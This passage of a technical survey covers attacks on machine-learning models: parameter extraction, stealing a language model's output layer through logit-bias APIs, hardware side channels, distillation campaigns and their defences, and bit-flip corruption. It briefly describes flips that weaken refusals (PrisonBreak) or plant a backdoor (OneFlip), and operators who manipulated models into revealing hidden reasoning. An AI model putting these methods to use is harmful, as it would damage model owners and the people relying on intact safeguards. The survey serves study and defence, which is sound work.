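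Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture, can send any numbers as input, and gets answers computed with 64-bit precision. Researchers are relaxing the first assumption, for example in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026). The other two are harder to relax. Liu and colleagues searched inputs between −1,000 and 1,000, while an ordinary image file allows only 256 brightness levels per colour channel. Many deployed models also compute with 16 bits or fewer for speed, which makes the tiny changes in slope that the attacks measure harder to detect.

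Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adding noise, detecting the attack or returning only labels would each easily defeat their method. Returning only labels no longer prevents extraction, though it makes it harder. Cryptographic protocols that let a customer use a model without seeing its weights don't help, because these attacks need only the model's outputs.

### The output layer of a language model

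Language models are much larger, but their last layer has a weakness that doesn't depend on bends. Before this layer, the model represents the text so far as a list of d numbers, h, where d is the hidden width. The output layer multiplies h by a matrix W with one row per token:

z = W·h

The result z contains one logit per token. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the hidden width is 1,000, the model computes all 50,000 logits from only 1,000 hidden values.

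Take a toy model with six tokens and a hidden width of two. If h = (a, b), suppose the six logits are a, b, a + b, a − b, 2a + b and 2b. Three prompts might give these results:

| Hidden values | Logits |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, −1, 4, 4 |
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 2, 7, 2 |
| (4, 3) | 4, 3, 7, 1, 11, 6 |

An attacker who sees only a model's logits can use them to work out its hidden width. If the hidden width is two, for example, the attacker might collect lists of logits for three prompts and find that the third list is the sum of the first two. As long as neither of the first two lists is a multiple of the other, the logits for any other prompt will also be some combination of them. The number of lists needed to build all the others is called the rank, and here it is two, the same as the hidden width. For a real model, the attacker collects more lists than the likely width and calculates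 how many are independent, allowing for rounding.

The first two lists also reveal most of W. They form the columns of a matrix U = W·H, where H contains the two unknown pairs of hidden values. The attacker therefore knows W except for an unknown 2 × 2 transformation. No number of queries can determine that transformation, because transforming W and applying the reverse transformation to h leaves every logit unchanged. With 50,000 tokens and a width of 1,024, the output layer has about 51 million weights, while the unknown transformation has only about one million entries.

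Commercial services didn't return complete lists of logits, but some returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to any token's logit. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) combined these features in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* to reconstruct the full list. A large bias lifts a chosen token into the top five, and subtracting the bias from the result shows where the token would have ranked without it. The attack then repeats this for other tokens.

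For less than $20, they recovered the output layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to such a transformation, and found hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but withheld it at OpenAI's request, and estimated that recovering the model's whole output layer would cost less than $2,000. A parallel paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), estimated the same model's width at about 4,096, at a cost of under $1,000. It also noted that the set of logit lists a model can produce works as a fingerprint, which customers could use to detect when a provider has changed the model without telling them.

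OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned, which broke the version of the attack that needed fewer queries. If a service still offers the bias but no log-probabilities, an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, and work out the logit from the amount needed. This takes many more queries. Removing the bias as well would stop the attack, but some customers use it to ban or encourage particular words.

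*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues as evidence that even commercial models with billions of parameters are vulnerable. This is true of the output layer, which is a small part of a large model. In a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, a width of 16,000 and a vocabulary of 200,000, the output layer would hold about 0.3% of the parameters.

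Zhao and colleagues also judge complete recovery impractical at that scale, and the 2026 results on small networks support that judgment. A language model accepts tokens rather than arbitrary numbers, so an attacker can't move its input along a straight line. Most large models also use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so their scores have no sharp bends for an attacker to find.

### What the hardware gives away

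An attacker who can observe the computer running a model may learn its structure without relying on its answers. Larger layers take longer to run, so timing gives clues about their size. Someone running a program on the same processor can check which parts of the shared cache the model has just used, and infer from this how many times it repeated each step of a matrix multiplication. The chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary with the operation it is performing, so a recording of either may show where one layer ends and the next begins.

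In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2024) tested this on a Google Edge TPU, a commercial chip that runs neural networks on small devices. They recorded its electromagnetic emissions and compared each layer's signal with recordings of candidate layers. This identified the layers' settings, such as their type and size, with 99.91% accuracy. It did not recover the weights, but knowing the architecture is one requirement for most query attacks.

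Recovering weights from power measurements is harder. Attackers usually guess a weight, predict how power use would vary across many inputs if the guess were right, and keep the guess whose prediction best matches the recording. This is a standard way to steal encryption keys, but *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a study of convolutional image models with 16-bit arithmetic, argues that it works less easily on weights. The study also describes a combined approach by Coqueret and colleagues, who used electromagnetic measurements only to tell whether individual ReLU neurons were active, then calculated the weights by the cryptanalytic method.

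Chip designers can make these signals less informative by adding noise, shielding the chip or making operations take the same time regardless of the data. These measures usually make the chip slower or more expensive. Cloud operators can block the cache attack by not running different customers' programs on the same processor. Recording a chip's emissions usually requires physical access, so this threat is more serious for a camera or phone than for a server in a guarded data centre.

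### Stealing the weight files

An attacker who copies the stored files gets every parameter exactly, whatever the model's size. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA language models online about a week after Meta had begun sharing them with approved researchers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), an analysis for the US research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff, exploiting software flaws and breaking into buildings. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states' highest-priority operations. Its main recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access, and protecting the weights in use as well as in storage. Developers can also strictly limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights, which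 gives defenders time to notice a theft. At 100 megabits per second, for example, sending a trillion 16-bit parameters (two terabytes) would take about 44 hours.

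## Copying a model by training on its answers

An attacker who can't steal a model's files or calculate its parameters can still train a second model to give the same answers. Researchers call this functional extraction. The second model has its own parameters and often a different architecture. The method is distillation, which developers routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. It becomes an attack when the first model's owner hasn't authorised it.

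### The procedure

The attacker works in four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs.
2. Send them to the target and store its answers.
3. Train the substitute to give the same answers to the same inputs.
4. Compare the two models on fresh inputs, and return to the first step if they don't match well enough.

If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can train on them directly:

minimise over θ′: Eₓ [ KL( p(x) ‖ p′(x) ) ]

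Here p(x) is the target's list of probabilities for the query x, p′(x) is the substitute's list, and θ′ is the substitute's parameters. KL is the same measure of difference that TRADES uses. A list such as "70% cat, 25% fox" shows that a picture is fairly close to a second class, which the label "cat" alone doesn't show.

Language models usually return only text, so the attacker trains the substitute to predict each token of the target's answer from the tokens before it:

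minimise over θ′: −Σₜ ln p′( yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ )

The copy learns to predict each token of the answer (y₁, y₂ and so on) from the prompt x and the tokens before it, so an answer of 2,000 tokens supplies 2,000 training examples, and more if it includes the reasoning behind the conclusion. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, the copy's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the attacker obtains and how much computation is available for training.

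An attacker can also use the target to score several answers from the substitute, then train the substitute with reinforcement learning to make the high-scoring ones more likely.

### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy's accuracy is the share of inputs it gets right. Its fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the target, including inputs the target gets wrong. Suppose a target and its copy each sort 90% of images correctly into two classes. Fidelity is 100% if they make the same mistakes and 80% if they have no mistakes in common. A copy that made no mistakes would have a fidelity of 90%.

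A competitor who wants a product needs accuracy, while someone preparing adversarial inputs needs fidelity, at least near the decision boundary, because the attack has to exploit weaknesses that the substitute and the target share. Exact recovery of the parameters gives almost perfect fidelity, but imitation seldom does, since the substitute learns the target's behaviour only around the inputs the attacker sent. For a language model, strict fidelity is hard even to define, because the model may word its answer differently each time. People who copy language models mostly judge their copies by benchmark scores, which measure accuracy.

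### Choosing the queries

Suppose the linear classifier returns only labels, and its bias puts a mid-grey image on the decision boundary. An attacker sends images made of random pixels, then estimates each pixel's weight by comparing its average brightness in the images labelled positive with its average in those labelled negative. A copy built from 1,000 queries agrees with the original on about 71% of new random images, and one built from 10,000 agrees on about 88%.

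Well-chosen queries do much better. With the boundary search described earlier, an attacker needs only about 1,010 queries to find every weight's sign. If the attacker also guesses that all the weights have the same size, the copy will agree with the original on practically every image.

Active query selection applies the same idea to larger models. After each round of training, the attacker looks for the inputs the substitute is least certain about and sends those to the target next, because the target's answers to them are the most informative. This saves queries but requires training the substitute repeatedly.

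An attacker may also have no suitable inputs to begin with, for example if the target classifies private medical scans. In data-free extraction, a second network, the generator G, turns random numbers z into inputs:

minimise over θ′, maximise over G: E_z [ D( p(G(z)), p′(G(z)) ) ]

D measures how much the two models disagree. The generator learns to produce inputs that raise D, and the substitute then learns to lower it. Estimating the target's gradients takes many extra queries. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Maini and colleagues (2020) needed 20 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier this way, and the copy reached 92% of the original's accuracy. Attackers copying a language model rarely lack inputs, since they can write prompts themselves, have another model write them, or reuse real conversations.

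### Using a copy to attack the original

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that attackers can build a dangerous substitute for a model with little information about the original. They had MetaMind, an online service, train a network on handwritten digits, then attacked it as outsiders who could see only the labels it assigned.

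They started with no more than 150 digits and trained a first substitute on the service's labels. To choose new queries, they moved each image a small step in the direction that most changed the substitute's score for its label:

x_new = x + λ · sign( ∇ₓ s_y(x) )

Here s_y is the substitute's score for the label y that the service gave, and λ is the step size. The researchers sent the new images to the service, added them to the training set and repeated the process, using about 6,400 queries in all. The finished substitute classified about 81% of test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the target, MetaMind's network. Even so, the target misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial digits they crafted by applying the fast gradient sign method to the substitute. When they used the same strategy with a much simpler substitute, a logistic regression, models on Amazon's service misclassified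 96.19% of the adversarial inputs and models on Google's misclassified 88.94%.

Inputs that fooled the substitute often fooled the original model too, despite the substitute's mediocre accuracy. But the test was easy for the attacker, because the changes were large, up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 1, and small images of digits are among the easiest to attack.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

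By 2026, developers of leading language models were reporting copying on a far larger scale. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against a rubric for reinforcement learning and to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

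In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of training on its models' answers. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers seven laboratories and gives totals for five. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals.

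| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

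The other two are SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax, which it says set up a Claude reseller through a shell company to collect customers' exchanges. Alibaba's September total is more than five times its June total, although the periods overlap. Either the campaign accelerated after the letter or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

An exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Most of Zhipu's traffic over one ten-day period was for cleaning up reasoning it had already collected. Copying can also harm the copying firm's own customers. Anthropic found that Moonshot had silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, presented Claude's answers as its Kimi model's own, and saved at least some of them for training. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did much the same, and the material it forwarded included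 live passwords for a Russian government database.

On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a smaller campaign. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts to extract protected reasoning, the internal working that the company withholds from users. The operators manipulated models into restating the reasoning as visible text, without breaking its encryption. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports 16,000 suspicious requests from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by the time OpenAI stopped the campaign on 28 July. OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a core cluster, but was unsure whether all the activity was connected. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI didn't say how many attempts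 succeeded.

The US government has made similar accusations. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation. MeriTalk reports that the advisory names six Chinese companies and accuses them of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

### What the accused firms and other critics reply

Nearly all these figures come from companies describing their competitors, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. Anthropic says it made its February attributions with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations. OpenAI published no technical evidence for its attribution to Moonshot and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons.

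Michael Kratsios, a senior US official, said American intelligence indicated that Moonshot relied on Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model. Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* reports that Chinese officials called the claims unsubstantiated. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers outside the dispute also complained about the lack of evidence. Anthropic's September account doesn't settle whether Moonshot relied on Fable, because the Moonshot traffic it describes went mostly to Opus, a different Claude model.

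Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote about the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment at the time. They quote Tian Feng, who calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to kick away the ladder. Tian is a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, one of the firms Anthropic accused three months later.

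Many critics have pointed out that the accusers trained on other people's work without permission. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faces 12 copyright cases in New York. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their conduct differed from the Chinese firms' and received no answer.

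This criticism weakens the American companies' claim to be victims of theft, but it doesn't make the traffic figures less likely to be true. The strongest distinction the companies can draw comes from a 2023 copyright submission, in which Anthropic argued that training on books doesn't prevent their sale. A model distilled from Claude, however, competes directly with Claude. Authors can answer that text from language models also competes with their work, and that Anthropic's settlement, like its complaint against the Chinese laboratories, was about how the copier had obtained the material.

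It is also unclear how much the copying helped. Anthropic argued in February that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends in significant part on abilities extracted from American models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the benefit varies widely. It is large where a laboratory lacks its own training pipeline for a skill, but elsewhere it comes mostly from using a good model to process existing data. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That makes large gains plausible, but it doesn't measure how much any particular Chinese model gained from Claude.

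A copied model doesn't inherit the safeguards around the original. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic accuses Zhipu of extracting cyber skills from American models to build GLM-5.3. A US government centre judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable model with downloadable weights so far.

### Detecting the traffic and checking the customers

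An operator can look for signs of copying in its traffic. A single request for a careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts suggest copying. Anthropic also looks for shared payment methods, synchronised timing and prompts written to draw out the model's reasoning.

Limits on individual accounts catch only careless attackers. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through just over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. The requests that OpenAI flagged in July averaged four per account over two days. To detect a campaign like that, the operator has to link the accounts, and resellers make this harder by mixing copying traffic with ordinary customers' requests. One reseller's network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

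Banning accounts slows attackers if new ones are hard to create. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious activity and act against all its accounts together, and it can require suspicious customers to prove their identity. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week. This number is a better measure of effort than of success, because it would also rise if attackers replaced their accounts faster.

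Identity checks can't stop a laboratory from buying transcripts of legitimate customers' conversations. The only protection left in that case is to make the answers less useful for training.

### Changing the answers

A classifier's operator can distort the returned probabilities without changing the top label. This degrades a substitute model trained on the probabilities, but not one trained only on labels, such as the one Papernot and colleagues built. Operators of language models have to change the text itself, which is riskier because honest customers read it too.

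Antidistillation sampling, which Savani, Trockman and colleagues introduced in 2025, chooses words that a student model would learn badly from. It adjusts the logit of every candidate token v:

new logit of v = old logit of v + λ · Δ(v)

Δ(v) estimates how much worse a student would become at some chosen task, such as mathematics, after training on v. The operator can't see the attacker's student, so it uses a small stand-in with parameters φ. Let g be the gradient of the stand-in's loss on that task, so that a small step h along g makes the stand-in worse. Then:

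Δ(v) = ( ln p_{φ+hg}(v) − ln p_φ(v) ) / h

The method raises the logit of each token that the damaged stand-in makes more likely than the intact one does, because training on that token would push a student towards the same damage. In the original tests, students learned much less from the altered reasoning than from ordinary reasoning of similar accuracy. However, a larger λ also makes the target's own answers worse, and the stand-in has to run twice for every token. The method also depends on the attacker's student resembling the stand-in, and an attacker can have another model rewrite the text before training on it.

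A watermark helps an owner prove copying. In one common design, a secret key marks half the vocabulary as "green" at each position, and the model slightly favours green tokens. A student trained on this text picks up some of that preference. If 52% of its tokens are green instead of 50%, a sample of 10,000 tokens contains 5,200 green ones, four standard deviations above the 5,000 expected by chance. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, 2024) could detect such training with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Rewriting the training text weakens the signal.

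Honeypots are planted answers that no independent model is likely to give. The owner of the linear classifier could choose 20 secret images and deliberately label them wrongly. If an unrelated model had a 10% chance of making each mistake, its chance of making at least ten would be about seven in a million, so a suspect model that makes that many is probably a copy. But a copy repeats the mistakes only if its maker queried those images or very similar ones. An owner can make this more likely by planting false answers in replies to suspicious accounts, at the risk of misleading an honest customer. Watermarks and honeypots could supply the evidence that critics of the 2026 accusations asked for, especially if an independent body held the keys.

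Secretly changing answers can also damage users' trust in a company. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it made the model less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, without telling users when this happened. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers objected to the concealment. Those limits weren't a defence against distillation. The distillation safeguards were visible to users, according to the system card quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. But a company that secretly degraded answers to suspected copiers could expect the same reaction.

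### Hiding the reasoning

Both companies' main defence is now to withhold the model's reasoning and show a summary instead. Customers' software often has to return the reasoning with the next request, so the service sends it in encrypted form. Attackers responded by trying to make the models reveal the reasoning, and the services have since restricted where the encrypted version can be used.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, reports a test in which automated attackers adapted to the defences as they tried to recover a model's reasoning from an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning about the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKDIARIO. Because the attacks were adaptive, these results are more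 informative than those from a fixed list of prompts would be, though real attackers may find methods that OpenAI's six attacking models did not.

On 12 October Anthropic announced that its safeguards had reduced the data harvested by 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* specifies that this figure refers to reasoning tokens. Anyone with an account can still get final answers. An operator can count only the extraction it detects, so the real reduction may be smaller. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the results rest on internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will withstand new techniques.

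Training on less of a model's reasoning does not necessarily produce a much weaker copy. OpenAI trained two copies of one student model on a teacher's programming and defensive security work. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw what a normal user sees, including summaries. OKDIARIO reports that the first copy usually did better after initial training. After further training, it did better only with the most computation tested, and the second copy did better with less. The experiment suggests that visible answers are very useful for copying a model, though OpenAI still concludes that hiding reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills.

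This defence also causes problems for honest developers. Many applications edit earlier parts of a conversation, for instance to shorten it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on the newest Claude models, the service returns an error if anything before the hidden reasoning has changed. Developers can avoid the error by dropping the reasoning, but the model may then produce significantly more tokens, which they pay for. The rule first applied to accounts created from 31 August 2026, and it applies to all API accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

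Anthropic says its classifier for extraction attempts has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, which would mean it wrongly blocks fewer than 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Clubic reports that since 24 September the company has also charged for some blocked requests that produced no answer. This makes repeated probing more expensive for attackers, but honest customers may also have to pay when the classifier blocks their requests by mistake.

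## Changing a few stored bits to corrupt a model

An attacker with write access to a stored model can corrupt it by flipping bits. Hardware faults such as Rowhammer flip bits one at a time, so the attacker has to find the few that do the most damage.

### How memory stores a weight

Many models store their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. In the standard 16-bit format, one bit gives the sign, five give the exponent e and ten give the fraction m:

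value = (−1)^sign × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1,024)

Suppose the linear classifier uses this format. A weight of 0.1 is about 1.6 × 2⁻⁴, so e is 11, or 01011 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to e, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶ and turns 0.1 into about 6,550. The other 999 weights together can contribute at most about 100 to the score, so this one outweighs them all whenever its pixel is brighter than about 0.015. The classifier then labels almost every image positive.

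Language models often use bfloat16 (BF16), which has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. It covers a much wider range of values, so the same flip changes the stored value even more.

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, usually as an integer that the program multiplies by a shared step. With eight bits b₇ to b₀:

weight = step × (−128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + … + 2b₁ + b₀)

With a step of 0.001, a weight of 0.1 is stored as the integer 100. Flipping the top bit turns 100 into −28, which moves the weight by 0.128, the most that any single flip can move it.

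| Format | Flipped bit | 0.1 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | Lowest fraction bit | 0.10004 |
| 16-bit floating point | Sign | −0.1 |
| 16-bit floating point | Top exponent bit | About 6,550 |
| BF16 | Top exponent bit | About 3.4 × 10³⁷ |
| 8-bit integer, step 0.001 | Lowest bit | 0.101 |
| 8-bit integer, step 0.001 | Top bit | −0.028 |

The step is usually a floating-point number, so a quantized model still has some very sensitive bits. Flipping the sign bit of the linear classifier's step would reverse the sign of all 1,000 weights.

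### Random flips and chosen flips

Suppose half of the classifier's 8-bit weights are positive and the input pixels are close to mid-grey. A hundred random bit flips typically shift the score by about 0.26, because most hit low-value bits and the increases and decreases partly cancel. An attacker who flips the top bits of 100 positive weights lowers the score by 6.4. For the image that scores +2, 32 such flips are enough to change the decision.

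Random flips are riskier in a 16-bit floating-point model, where one bit in 16 is a top exponent bit. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) found that flipping this bit in one randomly chosen weight broke a floating-point version of ResNet-18, an image classifier. In an 8-bit version, 100 random flips lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Searching for the most damaging bits

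The 8-bit ResNet-18 has about 93 million weight bits, far too many to test one by one. Rakin and colleagues therefore used gradients to choose which bits to test. The slope of the loss for a bit follows from the slope for its weight:

slope for bit i = slope for the weight × step × place value of bit i

The place value is −128 for the top bit and 64, 32 and so on for the others. Their method, progressive bit search, works as follows:

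1. Run a small batch of images through the model and compute the slope for every bit. The model's own original answers serve as the correct labels, so the attacker needs no labelled data.
2. In each layer, take the bit with the steepest slope. If flipping it should raise the loss, flip it, measure the new loss and restore the bit.
3. Compare the layers and permanently flip the bit that raised the loss most.
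4. Recompute the slopes on the altered model and repeat.

The second step of the search measures the loss directly because a slope predicts only the effect of a small change, and flipping a high-value bit is a large change.

In 2019, 13 bit flips chosen this way cut ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 needed 11 flips and AlexNet 17. The researchers simulated the flips in software. Their attacker knew all the weights and had 256 sample images, but no access to the training data.

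A few flips can ruin a whole network partly because later layers can amplify an early error. In VGG-16, 20 flips in the first layer cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 10%, no better than guessing, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 84.6%. Rakin and colleagues caution that this explanation may not hold for every architecture, since in ResNets the flips found by the search were spread fairly evenly across the layers.

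In a real memory chip, an attacker can flip only some of the bits, and each of those in only one direction, either from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. *DeepHammer* (2020) adapted the search to this limit by going down a ranked list of bits and skipping any that the attacker could not flip as required in the victim's memory.

### One flip in a language model

Language models have far more parameters than ResNet-18, so one might expect them to tolerate a few errors. In *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025), researchers instead made them fail with one flip. They avoided flips that create extreme values, since these can crash the program or stand out when someone inspects the weights. If a layer's weights range from −1 to 1, the search rejects a flip that turns 0.5 into 32,768 but accepts one that turns it into −0.5. It ranks each weight by:

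impact = |slope for the weight| × largest change that one flip can make within the layer's range

The search then tries the 100 best candidates one at a time. Guo and colleagues tested seven models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters on two benchmarks. In BF16, flipping a single bit cut accuracy to 0% for every model on both benchmarks. The largest model, Qwen3-14B, fell from 77% to 0% on a broad knowledge test, and the search took about 18 minutes on one graphics processor. These are the best results of three runs, each scored on 100 examples. The flips were simulated, and the attacker needed the weights and sample questions.

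Guessing would score 25% on that knowledge test, so a score of zero suggests that the models had mostly stopped giving valid answers. An operator would probably notice such a failure quickly.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, searched a model's weight file for sensitive bits, then used Rowhammer, a physical attack on memory, to flip one in as little as 31.7 seconds. The flip cut accuracy from 73.5% to 0%. They also report single flips that make a model produce harmful text. But those flips cut average accuracy to 5.2%, compared with 57.3% after random flips, so the harmful text came from models that had largely stopped working.

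Most of these attackers need the victim's exact weights. Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Hands*, tried to remove that requirement. Their attacker knows only the architecture and searches a public model that shares it. The search picks the layer that most changes the spread of the values passing through it, then scores each weight in that layer without computing gradients:

importance of weight W_ij = |W_ij| × ‖A_j‖₂

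The attacker runs the model on some public text and ranks its weights, with large weights on large inputs scoring highest. The attacker then tries flipping the top bit of each leading candidate and keeps the first flip that does enough damage. In simulation, at most 16 flips ruined text generation in the 8-bit models.

One set of flips, found with a public science quiz, damaged a model on every other task tested, which supports the claim that the attacker doesn't need the victim's data. The claim about weights has less support, because the reported tests moved the flips to new tasks, not to separately fine-tuned copies of the model. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) offers some indirect support. Flips chosen on a language model at least halved the accuracy of vision-language models built on it when applied at the same positions.

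### Choosing the wrong answer

A more careful attacker may want the model to give one false answer and otherwise work normally. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, changed the search in two ways. The loss now covers only the words the attacker wants in the answer, and it falls as the model becomes more likely to write them. The search also rates each promising flip by its side effects:

rating = relative fall in the target loss − relative fall in accuracy on unrelated questions

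Four bit flips made an 8-bit version of Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison as the first US president and Chimborazo as the highest mountain. The other two models needed 7 to 14 flips. The attack works best when the false answer is already somewhat plausible to the model. Making Qwen3-8B answer "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" took 32 flips and reduced its accuracy on a mathematics test to 60%, compared with 81% after the four-flip attack.

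The side effects are hard to judge because the published comparison has no scores for the unaltered models. The researchers tested only these two target questions and did not report whether reworded questions still produced the false answers. The attacker again needed full access to the weights. Guo and colleagues describe flipping bits physically on a desktop computer with older DDR3 memory, but give no separate results for those flips.

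Flipping chosen bits can also weaken a model's refusals. The PrisonBreak attack made language models comply with harmful requests by flipping fewer than 25 bits. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) lists PrisonBreak among the attacks that researchers have carried out physically, in this case on a graphics processor's memory.

The OneFlip attack put a backdoor in a full-precision neural network by physically flipping a single bit. The linear classifier shows how one flip can be enough. Suppose one corner pixel is black, with a value of zero, in every ordinary image. The attacker flips the top exponent bit of that pixel's 16-bit weight, turning 0.1 into 6,550. Ordinary images keep their scores because the weight is multiplied by zero, so an accuracy test on them would not reveal the backdoor. If the attacker later brightens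 the pixel by 0.01, the score rises by about 65. To plan this, the attacker has to know where the weight sits in memory and roughly what ordinary images look like.

### Flips in cached attention data

An attacker can also corrupt a model's answers without changing its weights, by flipping bits in the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results. When many requests begin with the same text, such as an application's standing instructions, the serving software vLLM stores the results for that text once and reuses them. A flipped bit in the shared copy can therefore affect every request that uses it.

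Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated this on Qwen3-8B, flipping one bit of a randomly chosen cached number in each of 2,400 trials. A flip in the lowest fraction bit changed 20% of the answers that used the cached text, while a flip in the top exponent bit changed 92% and usually reduced the output to meaningless repetition. For 13 of the 16 bit positions, the answers almost always stayed fluent. Answers to requests that began with different text did not change. The damage didn't fade over the next 100 requests, because the server kept reusing the corrupted copy.

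The researchers counted any difference in wording as a changed answer, so many of the changes were harmless. In one example, the model suggested "Oxygen" instead of "Helium" as the name of an atom. The attacker cannot choose what changes. The attacker does not need to search the weights, but must flip a bit in a particular block of cached data. Yamamoto and Matsuura assumed that the attacker could flip any bit there, which nobody has demonstrated physically for a shared cache. They cite CacheTrap as a physical attack on the temporary cache of a single request.

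### Flips that keep a model writing

Bit flips can also make a model waste computation by generating overly long answers. The logit of the end-of-sequence token is a weighted sum of the model's hidden values, which, unlike pixels, can be much larger than 1. If a hidden value is usually about 50, a flip that lowers its weight by 0.128 lowers the logit by about 6.4, well over the 4.2 reduction that produced 32,000-token answers in the earlier example.

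Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BitHydra*, search only the weights that produce this one logit. Every other token keeps its logit, so the relative odds between any two of them stay the same:

P(i)/P(j) = e^(zᵢ − zⱼ)

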